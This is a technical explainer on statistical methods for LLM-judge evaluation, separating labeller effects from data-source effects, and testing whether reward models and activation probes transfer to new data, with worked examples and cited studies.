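Correcting a judge's scores requires human labels, so the judge is useful only if it reduces the number needed. The Rogan-Gladen estimate sometimes needs more labels than an evaluation without a judge would need for the same precision. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 200 calibration labels gave a margin of error of about 9 points. If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the test corpus, the margin would have been about 7 points, and the estimate would have required no assumption about the judge.

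Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where the model is right half the time. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was good enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. Reusing old calibration labels would make the method cheaper, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new corpus.

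Prediction-powered inference can avoid this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on the other items − judge's mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simplest form, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge scores. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. If judge labels are unlimited, the share of human labels saved for the same precision is ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge scores on one model's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that when both scores are binary, no other unbiased method that uses only these scores can save more.

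A judge that agrees with people on most answers may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In the example of A and B, the judge agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers, but ρ² is only 0.28 for A and 0.30 for B, so a developer would still need more than two-thirds as many human labels as without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model is right. Correction then saves at most half the human labels, however many items the judge labels. The theorem applies to binary scores and agreement of at least 50%.

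A small case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. At best, the judge finds all 10 bad answers but also rejects 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44. If e is both the share of bad answers and the judge's error rate, the best possible value is:

ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

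This is always below one half and approaches it as e gets smaller. At worst, the judge passes all 100 answers. It still agrees with people on 90 of them, but its labels don't show which answers are bad, so it saves nothing.

The maximum saving in labels depends on how good the judge is relative to the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from half to three-quarters. A stronger judge can therefore save more labels when it evaluates weaker models, but the maximum falls back to half when a new model is at least as good as the judge. Larger savings are also possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

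In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B too, but it stayed below half for models closer to the judge's level or above it.

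A developer comparing two models can apply the correction directly to the difference between their scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, did this with six collections of machine translations. For each sentence, there is a difference between people's ratings of the two systems' translations, and a difference between the automatic metric's scores for them. The share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between these two differences. A metric whose scores reflect how hard a sentence is to translate, but not which system translated it better, saves no labels. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can save as many labels as one that scores the better translation higher, because λ can be negative.

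Corrected scores can also fail to detect real differences. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 ways of reducing errors when researchers use LLM labels to test hypotheses, using 37 annotation tasks from social science. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when human and LLM labels were mixed without correction. These tests did not compare models, but the same trade-off applies to model comparisons. Corrected scores may no longer put the wrong model first, yet be too imprecise to establish which model is better.

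## Separating the labeller effect from the source effect

If a judge-labelled validation set and a human-labelled gold set come from different sources, they differ in both texts and labeller. To measure each effect separately, a developer can have the judge label the gold texts and have people label a random sample of the validation texts, using the same instructions as for the gold set. The developer then scores every model on all four combinations of texts and labeller.

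Take the models A and B that sorted posts into toxic and harmless. Their scores on the validation texts are those from the earlier example, and the scores on the gold texts are new:

| Texts | Labeller | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Judge | 79% | 83% | −4 |
| Validation | People | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Gold | Judge | 72% | 80% | −8 |
| Gold | People | 74% | 75% | −1 |

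The developer originally had only the top and bottom rows. Between the gold set and the validation set, A's lead changes from −1 to −4, a total of −3 points. The four rows give two ways to divide that total:

| Order of the changes | Source effect | Labeller effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, then labeller | +6 | −9 | −3 |
| Labeller, then texts | +4 | −7 | −3 |

With human labels, moving from the gold texts to the validation texts raises A's lead from −1 to +5. Replacing the human labels with the judge's then lowers it to −4. In the other order, switching to the judge's labels on the gold texts lowers the lead from −1 to −8, and moving to the validation texts then raises it to −4.

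The two orders differ by 2 points because the effects interact. Using the judge's labels reduces A's lead by 9 points on the validation texts but by only 7 on the gold texts. The labeller effect on the lead depends on the share of disputed items and on the models' siding rates, both of which can vary between corpora. On the validation texts, the share is 15% and the siding rates are 0.4 and 0.7. A share of 10% and siding rates of 0.4 and 0.75 on the gold texts would produce the 7-point reduction.

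Which order to use depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to trust the validation set needs the −9, which is the judge's effect on those texts. Someone considering replacing the gold set's human labellers with the judge needs the −7. Averaging the two orders gives −8 and +5, which still add up to −3, but the averages don't describe either corpus.

### Effects that cancel

Both original sets rank B first only because the two effects partly cancel, though a developer would probably take the agreement as confirmation that B is better. A leads by 5 points when people label the validation texts. If those texts resemble the ones the model will handle, and people's labels are the standard, the developer should choose A.

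If the gold texts are closer to the intended use, B is the better choice by only one point, and the judge's labels would inflate that lead to 8 points. In either case, the small difference between the original leads of −4 and −1 is not evidence that the judge's labels are harmless.

The developer can complete one of the two orders without any new human labels by having the judge label the gold texts. With those labels, the developer can see that the judge lowers A's lead by 7 points on the gold texts. If the judge had the same effect on the validation texts, people would put A ahead by 3 points on them, which is close to the true 5. Correcting scores with labels from another corpus relies on the same assumption, which the developer can test directly by having people label some of the validation texts.

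### A search collection with all four combinations

Few published datasets have both human and model labels on both human-written and model-written text. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does, from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. GPT-4 and T5, a smaller model from Google, were given passages and wrote a query that each passage would answer. Professional assessors discarded about two-thirds of these synthetic queries, which left 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5. The assessors then graded passages for those 31 queries and for 51 real ones, and GPT-4 graded the same passages.

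The team ranked 31 search systems and compared each ranking with the one from real queries and human labels:

| Queries | Labeller | Tau | Pairs in opposite order, out of 465 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | People | 0.82 | about 43 |
| Synthetic | GPT-4 | 0.86 | about 33 |

Changing both the queries and the labeller changed the ranking less than changing the queries alone. This could happen if the two effects partly cancel. But there were only 31 synthetic queries, and the paper gives no error bars, so the difference of ten pairs could also be due to chance.

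GPT-4's overall agreement with the assessors was almost the same on real queries (kappa 0.24) and synthetic ones (0.26), but its errors differed. When assessors gave a passage the top grade, GPT-4 also did so 48% of the time on real queries and 28% of the time on synthetic ones. The labeller effect could therefore still depend on the query source, despite the similar kappas.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, fitted a regression to the same collection, with a score for every system and query under each labeller. Other things being equal, systems scored 0.059 higher in NDCG on GPT-4's queries than on the rest when people supplied the labels, but only 0.019 higher when GPT-4 did. On mean average precision (MAP), another measure of ranking quality, the difference was 0.030 with human labels and 0.056 with GPT-4's, so the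 sign of the interaction between labeller and query source depended on the measure. Both interactions were only just statistically significant, and the regression probably overstates their significance because it treats different systems' scores on the same query as independent, apart from adjusting for the query's length and difficulty.

The regression estimated the labeller's effect on the score gaps between types of system, as well as on the scores themselves. Moving from human to GPT-4 labels raised the MAP of GPT-based systems by 0.032 more than that of traditional systems, but the difference on NDCG was not significant. The regression did not estimate how the source of the queries affected these gaps, although the data would allow it.

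The labelling procedure can matter more than the texts even when people supply all the labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) studied classifiers that identify how two sentences are connected, for example by cause or contrast. People labelled the 1,200 test items in two ways, by inserting a linking word such as "because" and by writing a question and answer that expressed the connection. Classifiers trained on linking-word labels did worse when either the type of text or the labelling task changed, but changing the task had the larger effect. A bigger difference between the types of text might have reversed that result.

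### How many labels to collect

A developer can measure the labeller effect more precisely with more human labels. If people label 200 validation texts and 15% are disputed, all the information about the effect comes from about 30 texts. The standard error is about 2.5 points for the share of disputed texts and 2.7 points for the labeller effect on one model's score.

The effect on A's lead is less certain. Its standard error is 2.9 points if B gives the judge's label on every disputed item where A does, and 4.0 points if the two models' choices on those items are unrelated. In either case, an effect of −9 points would be more than two standard errors from zero. But 200 labels are too few to establish an interaction of −2 points, and even halving the standard error would take 800 labels.

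Developers should score both models on the same items, because an item that is easy for one is usually easy for the other:

variance of the gap = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance of the scores

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from a shared sample "free", because scores tend to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. If A and B each had their own sample of 200 human-labelled validation texts, the gap between them would have a standard error of 4.0 points. If they shared one sample of 200, and exactly one of them was right on 15% of the texts, the standard error would be 2.7 points with half as many labels. The paper also gives a version of the formula that treats each group of related items, such as posts from one thread, as a unit.

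In classification, a developer can save more labels by choosing which texts people see. If A and B give a text the same label, that text adds nothing to the gap between their scores, whoever supplies the reference label. So all 200 texts can be ones on which the models differ. If they differ on 15% of a large validation set, the standard error of the labeller effect on A's lead falls to between 1.0 and 1.4 points. However, this sample measures only the gap between these two models. The developer would need a different sample to estimate their individual scores or add a third model.

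### Comparing labellers on shared kinds of text

Sometimes a developer cannot get a second label for any text, for example because the gold texts are confidential. The method that Cai and colleagues developed, called DISDE, can still estimate the labeller effect if some kinds of text occur in both corpora. It uses an intermediate mix of these shared kinds of text. Going from the gold set to the validation set, the change in a model's score is the sum of three terms:

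1. the change from gold texts to shared texts, with people's labels
2. the change from people's labels to the judge's, on shared texts
3. the change from shared texts to validation texts, with the judge's labels

The second term is the labeller effect, and the other two make up the source effect. The method works for any score that is an average over items, including A's lead in accuracy, but it doesn't apply directly to F1. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses the same three terms to compare real consumers' answers with those of consumers simulated by an LLM.

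The shared mix gives most weight to texts that are common in both corpora. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a text x in the two corpora, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to:

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For example, if assistant answers make up 80% of the validation set and 30% of the gold set, and forum posts make up the rest of each, the shared mix is 58% assistant answers and 42% forum posts. A source that appears in only one set has no weight in the shared mix. Cai and colleagues note that the shared mix can be defined in other ways, but they found that the choice made little difference to their conclusions.

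Real texts rarely fall into such neat categories, so the method uses a classifier to predict which corpus a text comes from. If the corpora are the same size, each gold text is weighted by the predicted probability that it came from the validation set, and each validation text by the predicted probability that it came from the gold set. A gold text with a 95% predicted probability of being gold has a weight of 0.05, while one that could equally have come from either corpus has a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of a model's results on the gold texts estimates its score on the shared texts with human labels, and the weighted average on the validation texts estimates its score on the shared texts with the judge's labels.

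Cai and colleagues tested the method on the employment model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. These are the estimated contributions to the drop:

| Change | Contribution (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia's people to shared kinds of people | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| In employment rates among shared kinds of people | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| From shared kinds of people to Maryland's people | 1.4 | 0.7 |

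They had created this result deliberately by leaving education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people who looked the same in the data had jobs at different rates in the two states. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

A missing feature could make a source effect look like a labeller effect. Suppose the classifier uses a text's topic and length but cannot detect sarcasm. If one corpus has more sarcastic posts, the method may match them with sincere posts in the other and include the difference in scores in the labeller term. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists omitted variables, measurement error and different definitions of the outcome among the possible causes of such a term. Items labelled by both a judge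 and humans avoid this ambiguity because the text is the same.

The choice of features can greatly affect how the method explains a drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues also examined two satellite-image classifiers that each lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. They described the images by the features each classifier had learned. For the ordinary classifier, the method attributed almost the whole drop to the change in images. The other classifier had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart, and the method attributed 5.3 points of its drop to a change in the relationship between features and labels.

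### When a classifier can tell the corpora apart

Giving the classifier more information about each text reduces the risk of missing something important, but it also makes the corpora easier to tell apart. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a small language model could identify with high accuracy which of several web collections a passage came from, even when the collections had been through similar filtering. People did much worse at the same task. If a classifier is nearly always confident, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few texts it can't classify confidently.

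Statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients. Both groups must include similar patients, a condition called overlap. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. In several of the cases it examines, overlap requires the two groups' average features to become almost identical.

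Some features that separate two corpora are unrelated to the labels. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated two groups that overlapped well on the one characteristic that mattered. When they replaced it with many indirect indicators, like those found in a text, the estimated probabilities of group membership moved towards 0 and 1 and the weights became unstable. A footer that appears only on forum posts could have the same effect in an evaluation set.

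*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes learning a reduced representation of each text that keeps the information needed for the comparison and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. A developer can do something similar manually by removing footers and other marks of origin and giving the classifier only features that could affect a label or a model's accuracy. The developer can then count the texts with substantial weights to see whether enough remain for a comparison.

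### Finding the texts behind a drop

An average effect can hide large differences within a corpus. The labeller effect of −9 on the validation texts could be −5 on assistant answers, which make up 80% of the texts, and −25 on forum posts. Scoring each source separately would show this. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT for cases where nobody knows in advance which subgroup to examine.

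The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and the largest acceptable drop in performance. SHIFT then tests whether a change in the inputs has caused a larger drop in any subgroup, and runs a separate test for a change in how labels depend on inputs. It uses half the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other half to test it, so a chance fluctuation in the first half cannot count as confirmation. If a test finds a subgroup, SHIFT runs further tests to look for variables that could explain the drop.

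In one case, a model that predicted whether patients would be readmitted to hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a second hospital. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients there. SHIFT's leading explanation was the number of emergency visits, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the drop from the change in inputs was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, if software cut long posts short in one text corpus but not in the other, the difference could look like a source effect.

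Singh, Xia and colleagues also tried SHIFT on a classifier of toxic comments, which was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. Although this average drop was small, SHIFT found a subgroup, containing at least 5% of the comments, in which the change in texts had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Comments in this subgroup more often discussed politics, race and identity. The test for a change in labelling detected none, which is plausible because all the labels came from the same dataset.

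A negative result from SHIFT is weak evidence that no subgroup is affected. In a simulation where the labels had changed for about 8% of the items, SHIFT detected the change in only 56% of runs. The team recommends using subgroups of at least 100 items. The tests for explanations also need variables that people can interpret, which raw text does not provide.

### When the effects cannot be separated

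If a judge has labelled only assistant answers and people have labelled only forum posts, the two effects cannot be separated. In the example, the developer would know only that A's lead was −4 on one set and −1 on the other, a difference of −3. That difference could come from a labeller effect of −3 with no source effect, from −9 with +6, or from +20 with −23. More judge-labelled assistant answers and human-labelled forum posts would make the estimate of −3 more precise, but would not show how to divide it between the two effects.

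Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of a change in labelling is undefined when the corpora do not overlap, because the data contain no information about how one labeller would label the other's texts. Their alternative pairs each text with similar texts in the other corpus and compares the labels within each pair. This can always be calculated, but it doesn't isolate the labeller effect. The measure would show a large change in labelling even if one person labelled both corpora, calling every assistant answer harmless and every forum post toxic.

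Unlabelled texts cannot solve the problem either. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) describe two datasets with identical inputs. A method that uses only the inputs would detect no change between them, even if the labels were completely different. Replacing the labeller of a fixed set of texts creates this situation. Chen and colleagues show that one can sometimes estimate a change in performance without new labels, but only by assuming that most relationships in the data have stayed the same.

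A lack of items with both labels matters less when the corpora overlap. In the search data that Otero and colleagues used, people labelled 43 of the 200 queries from 2019 and GPT-4 labelled the rest. No query had both kinds of label, but all 200 came from the same track. If the 43 were a random sample of the 200, any difference in the rankings beyond chance would be a labeller effect. If the organisers chose them by some criterion, such as a suitable number of relevant passages, the difference could also include a source effect.

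## Testing whether a learned signal will transfer

Developers also train classifiers, reward models and probes on labelled text, then use them on text that nobody has labelled. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to give the better answer a higher score. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, like the one Afzal and colleagues trained to predict whether Llama would solve a maths problem. Developers usually set aside a random share of the labelled items and measure accuracy on those. But these test items have the same labeller and sources as the training items, so any shortcut that works on the training items works on them too.

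Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, show how badly a shortcut can fail elsewhere. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Some datasets record people's preferences, some an AI's preferences, and some the verdict of a benchmark. For each pair, 21 LLM judges decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity or correctness. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and Cao and colleagues kept only the comparisons that came out the same way both times. They then measured how often the response with more of an attribute was the one that the dataset's label favoured. These are medians across the judges:

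| Rule for choosing a response | Nectar (AI preferences) | PPE Best-of-K (correctness benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more verbose | 79% | 27% |
| Choose the more concise | 34% | 78% |

A classifier that had learned only to choose the more verbose answer would score about 79% on held-out pairs from Nectar, which might satisfy a developer. On PPE Best-of-K, it would do much worse than chance. Pooling all 17 datasets hides the problem, because the pooled figure for verbosity is 59%, which looks harmless. Correctness is a more dependable signal, because the response that judges considered more correct matched the label more than half the time in every dataset.

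The judges assessed verbosity and correctness by impression, and nobody counted words or checked answers. The judges found correctness harder to assess than verbosity. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more verbose in 92.5% of the comparisons both could make, but on which had the more correct final answer in only 66%. A judge may also call a response more correct because it already prefers that response. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop from 79% to 27% both to what the labels reward and to how each dataset's creators paired the responses, so the labeller explains only part of it.

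Agreement between several judges does not show that a learned signal will transfer either, because judges often make the same errors. In Cao and colleagues' data, when two judges chose the same winner, the dataset's label favoured the other response 24% of the time.

### Transfer tables

A transfer table shows what happens when the training data and the test data come from different places. The developer trains one copy of the classifier on each dataset and tests every copy on the held-out part of every dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the shares of pairs in which the reward model chose the labelled winner, for three datasets about helpfulness:

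| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The table is easier to interpret down the columns than along the rows. Along the top row, accuracy falls by 18.4 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. But even the reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 72.6% there, so 6.7 of those points come from a harder or noisier test set. The other 11.7 come from training on a different dataset. In every column, the reward model trained on that column's dataset scores highest, by 4 to 8 points. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the same pattern in most cases for a partly overlapping group of datasets.

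Held-out accuracy can even be higher for the version that transfers worse. Le and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from a smaller model, using two methods. One imitated the labels, and the other also encouraged confident predictions, so that the reward model would copy fewer of the smaller model's mistakes.

| Trained on HelpSteer3 with a small model's labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
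|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| With encouragement to be confident | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose plain imitation, which does worse on both other datasets. The confident version's advantage was less consistent when Le and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen models, so the example shows how the test can mislead but is not grounds for recommending the method.

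A table of this kind cannot show why transfer fails, because the datasets differ in several ways. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two responses; in HelpSteer3, several annotators gave graded preferences; and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses. The prompts and writing styles also differ, and Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3. Averaged over all their experiments, Le and colleagues found that switching datasets lowered scores by 5.2 points and that plain imitation of the small model's labels lowered them by another 1.2. But the small model had learned from the original labels of the same dataset, so imitating an independent judge might lower scores much more.

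To test the effect of changing only the labeller, a developer can train one copy of the model on the judge's labels and another on human labels for the same texts, then score both copies against both kinds of label on new texts from the same source. If the judge-trained copy scores higher than the other against judge labels but lower against human labels, it has learned something peculiar to the judge. This is the four-cell design with labellers in place of sources, and it requires human labels for both the training and test texts.

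A test of whether a signal transfers between data sources should use a single labeller for all the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that partly meets this condition. It used 10,000 training pairs from each of four datasets and a common test set relabelled by a single reward model. This removed differences in training set size and test labels, but the training labels still came from different labellers. Good results required both training data that covered the kinds of comparison in the test set and a clear gap between the scores of better and worse answers.

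### Holding out a whole source or labeller

A developer with only one dataset can test transfer if the data records who labelled each item or where it came from. The developer sets aside all the items from one labeller or source rather than a random sample, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each of the others.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran an early version of this test on three language-understanding datasets. They first trained BERT on each dataset twice, once as usual and once with a code in each example that identified its annotator:

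| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the model's input included the annotator's identity, although chance could explain the gain on CommonsenseQA. Who wrote a question should be irrelevant to whether an answer about science is right. Geva and colleagues then held out groups of five annotators who had each contributed few examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every group. On the other two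 datasets, accuracy dropped for about half the groups.

A low score on a new annotator might only mean that this person writes hard questions. To find out, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the held-out annotator's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples barely changed on MNLI, but on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA it rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive annotators. On those two datasets, BERT's low scores were due more to unfamiliar annotators than to hard questions.

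These annotators both wrote the examples and supplied the answers, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether BERT had learned their writing habits or their standards for a right answer. To separate the two, a developer would need to have one group of people write the texts and another label them, then hold out writers in one test and labellers in another.

Holding out a source works only if nothing from it influences training. A developer who uses the held-out source to choose settings, or to decide when to stop training, has fitted the classifier to it. The test is also too easy if the held-out source closely resembles one used in training. For example, holding out one of three similar forums gives little evidence of how the classifier will handle medical records.

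### Comparing with surface features

A simple classifier that uses only word counts, length or formatting gives a baseline for any learned signal. If it scores as well as the reward model or probe, the test set cannot show that the reward model or probe has learned more than these surface features.

Always choosing the longer response is a surprisingly strong baseline on Anthropic Helpful. In Le and colleagues' data, the preferred response is longer in 59% of that dataset's pairs, so the rule should score about 59%. The reward model trained to imitate a small model's labels on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, and the one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 61%. On three harmlessness datasets, the preferred response is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so the rule would do worse than chance.

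Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a number. The floor is the score that surface features alone achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows:

share of the headroom recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes that predict whether a statement is true. A baseline built from short sequences of letters and words was 97% to 99% accurate on two datasets that compare numbers, because the wording alone predicts the answer, so high scores within those datasets mean little. When Garg trained the baseline on the same two datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. With a ceiling of 100%, the probes recovered (97 − 49) / (100 − 49), or 94%, of the headroom. They had therefore learned something other than the wording of the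 number comparisons.

Other probes look less impressive against the baseline. Published probes could predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy, but the baseline reached 92% to 98% from the text alone. When Garg trained the baseline on conversations with GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations with Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so even obvious cues depend partly on which chatbot the user is talking to. Matching the baseline doesn't prove that a probe relies on those cues, because these conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, and a superficial probe and a sophisticated one would get similar scores on such texts.

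The best remedy is a test set in which surface features do not predict the label. XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, uses the same alarming words in both groups, so "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest and always tested them on types of request left out of training. Tsatsos compared the probes with a text-only classifier using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

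The probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. On an independent set of requests, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign requests in that set, so they had partly learned to detect alarming language. The independent set took its labels from other benchmarks, so the labeller changed along with the texts. Tsatsos also cites earlier work in which word counts detected malicious requests as accurately as probes did, and both failed on new data.

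A surface baseline can only reveal reliance on the features it includes. A developer who tests length but not formatting may conclude that a reward model measures quality when its scores actually depend on the number of bullet points. The sparse-autoencoder method can suggest features that nobody thought to include.

### Editing the style and keeping the content

Comparing with a baseline shows whether surface features could explain a score. To test whether those features change the prediction, the developer rewrites a text in another style with the same content and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Soumik did this with judges when he compared markdown with plain prose.

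In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made small edits to messages to test a probe that detects conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed. The team had already used a word-count classifier to remove training examples dominated by giveaway words, which was evidently not enough. They wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find such weaknesses, so the examples show that single words can mislead the probe, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

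Some predicted labels will change after any edit, because many texts lie close to the boundary between two labels. A neutral paraphrase that keeps the formatting gives an estimate of how many. If 12% of labels change when a developer removes the formatting and 10% change after the paraphrase, formatting accounts for very little of the change. The direction of the changes also matters, because changes that consistently favour one style would help any model that writes in it.

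A classifier that gives every text the same label would pass a test that changes only the style, so the developer also needs to test edits that change the content and keep the style. For example, adding a factual error to a well-formatted answer should lower its score.

Every style should also appear with both good and bad content. Cao and colleagues' sample from RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs correct answers in a plain style with wrong answers in an elaborate one, which exposes judges that favour elaborate answers. But when they fitted new attribute weights to those labels, several judges reached almost perfect agreement with them. A rule that always chose the plainer answer could do the same without checking correctness, but it would fail on a set where the good answers were elaborate.

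### Checking whether the signal predicts the source

A learned signal may track where a text comes from instead of what the label means. Suppose half the texts in a training set are assistant answers, of which 20% are toxic, and half are forum posts, of which 60% are toxic. A classifier that recognised only the source could label every assistant answer harmless and every forum post toxic. It would be right 70% of the time without detecting any toxicity, and it would mislabel most posts on a forum with polite users.

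Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators in each dataset from the examples they wrote. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 for those annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24% of the examples, its F1 for that person was 0.8. On MNLI, its scores were below 0.5. The results on the first two datasets show that the text contains information about who wrote it, but not that a classifier trained for the original task uses that information.

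A more direct check is to compare how well the classifier's score predicts the source with how well it predicts the label. If a toxicity score separates forum posts from assistant answers better than it separates toxic texts from harmless ones, it is probably detecting the source. But even a perfect toxicity classifier would identify the source 70% of the time in the example, because toxic texts are more common on the forum.

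Comparing sources within one label removes this complication. Among texts that people have labelled harmless, a sound classifier should give forum posts and assistant answers similar scores. If the forum posts score much higher, either the classifier is responding to the source or those posts are closer to being toxic, and reading a few dozen of them will usually show which. Accuracy within each source is also informative, because the source is then the same for every text and cannot help the classifier.

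Checkervarty (2026) removed one such shortcut from the test sets in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Most of the test sets for harmful replies contain each prompt twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that had learned only which topics tend to be dangerous would score no better than chance on them.

### From generated conversations to real ones

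Probes are a good test case for transfer. Real examples of dangerous conversations are scarce, so developers often have to train probes on text written by a language model, and the probes then have to work on conversations with real users.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural, including medical dialogues and chatbot conversations. The average AUC was above 0.91, which is not high enough for a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. When the threshold allowed 1% of low-stakes conversations to trigger an alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the test sources to the training data improved the results, which is evidence of a gap between generated and real text.

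GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the experiment changed the source of the conversations but not the labeller. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. This is less worrying because people's labels on a sample agreed well with GPT-4o's. But the team had discarded conversations that GPT-4o classed as ambiguous, and another labeller would be most likely to disagree on those.

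Checkervarty measured how much generated data a probe needs, for three things that a developer might want to detect. He divided the conversations for each into several kinds, such as medical transcripts or records of an AI using software tools. A transfer score is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The last column gives the median number of generated conversations that produced half of the total improvement from training:

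| What the probe detects | Kinds | Transfer score, generated data | Transfer score, real data | Conversations for half the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 |
| Replies harmful to a person | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 22 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 164 |

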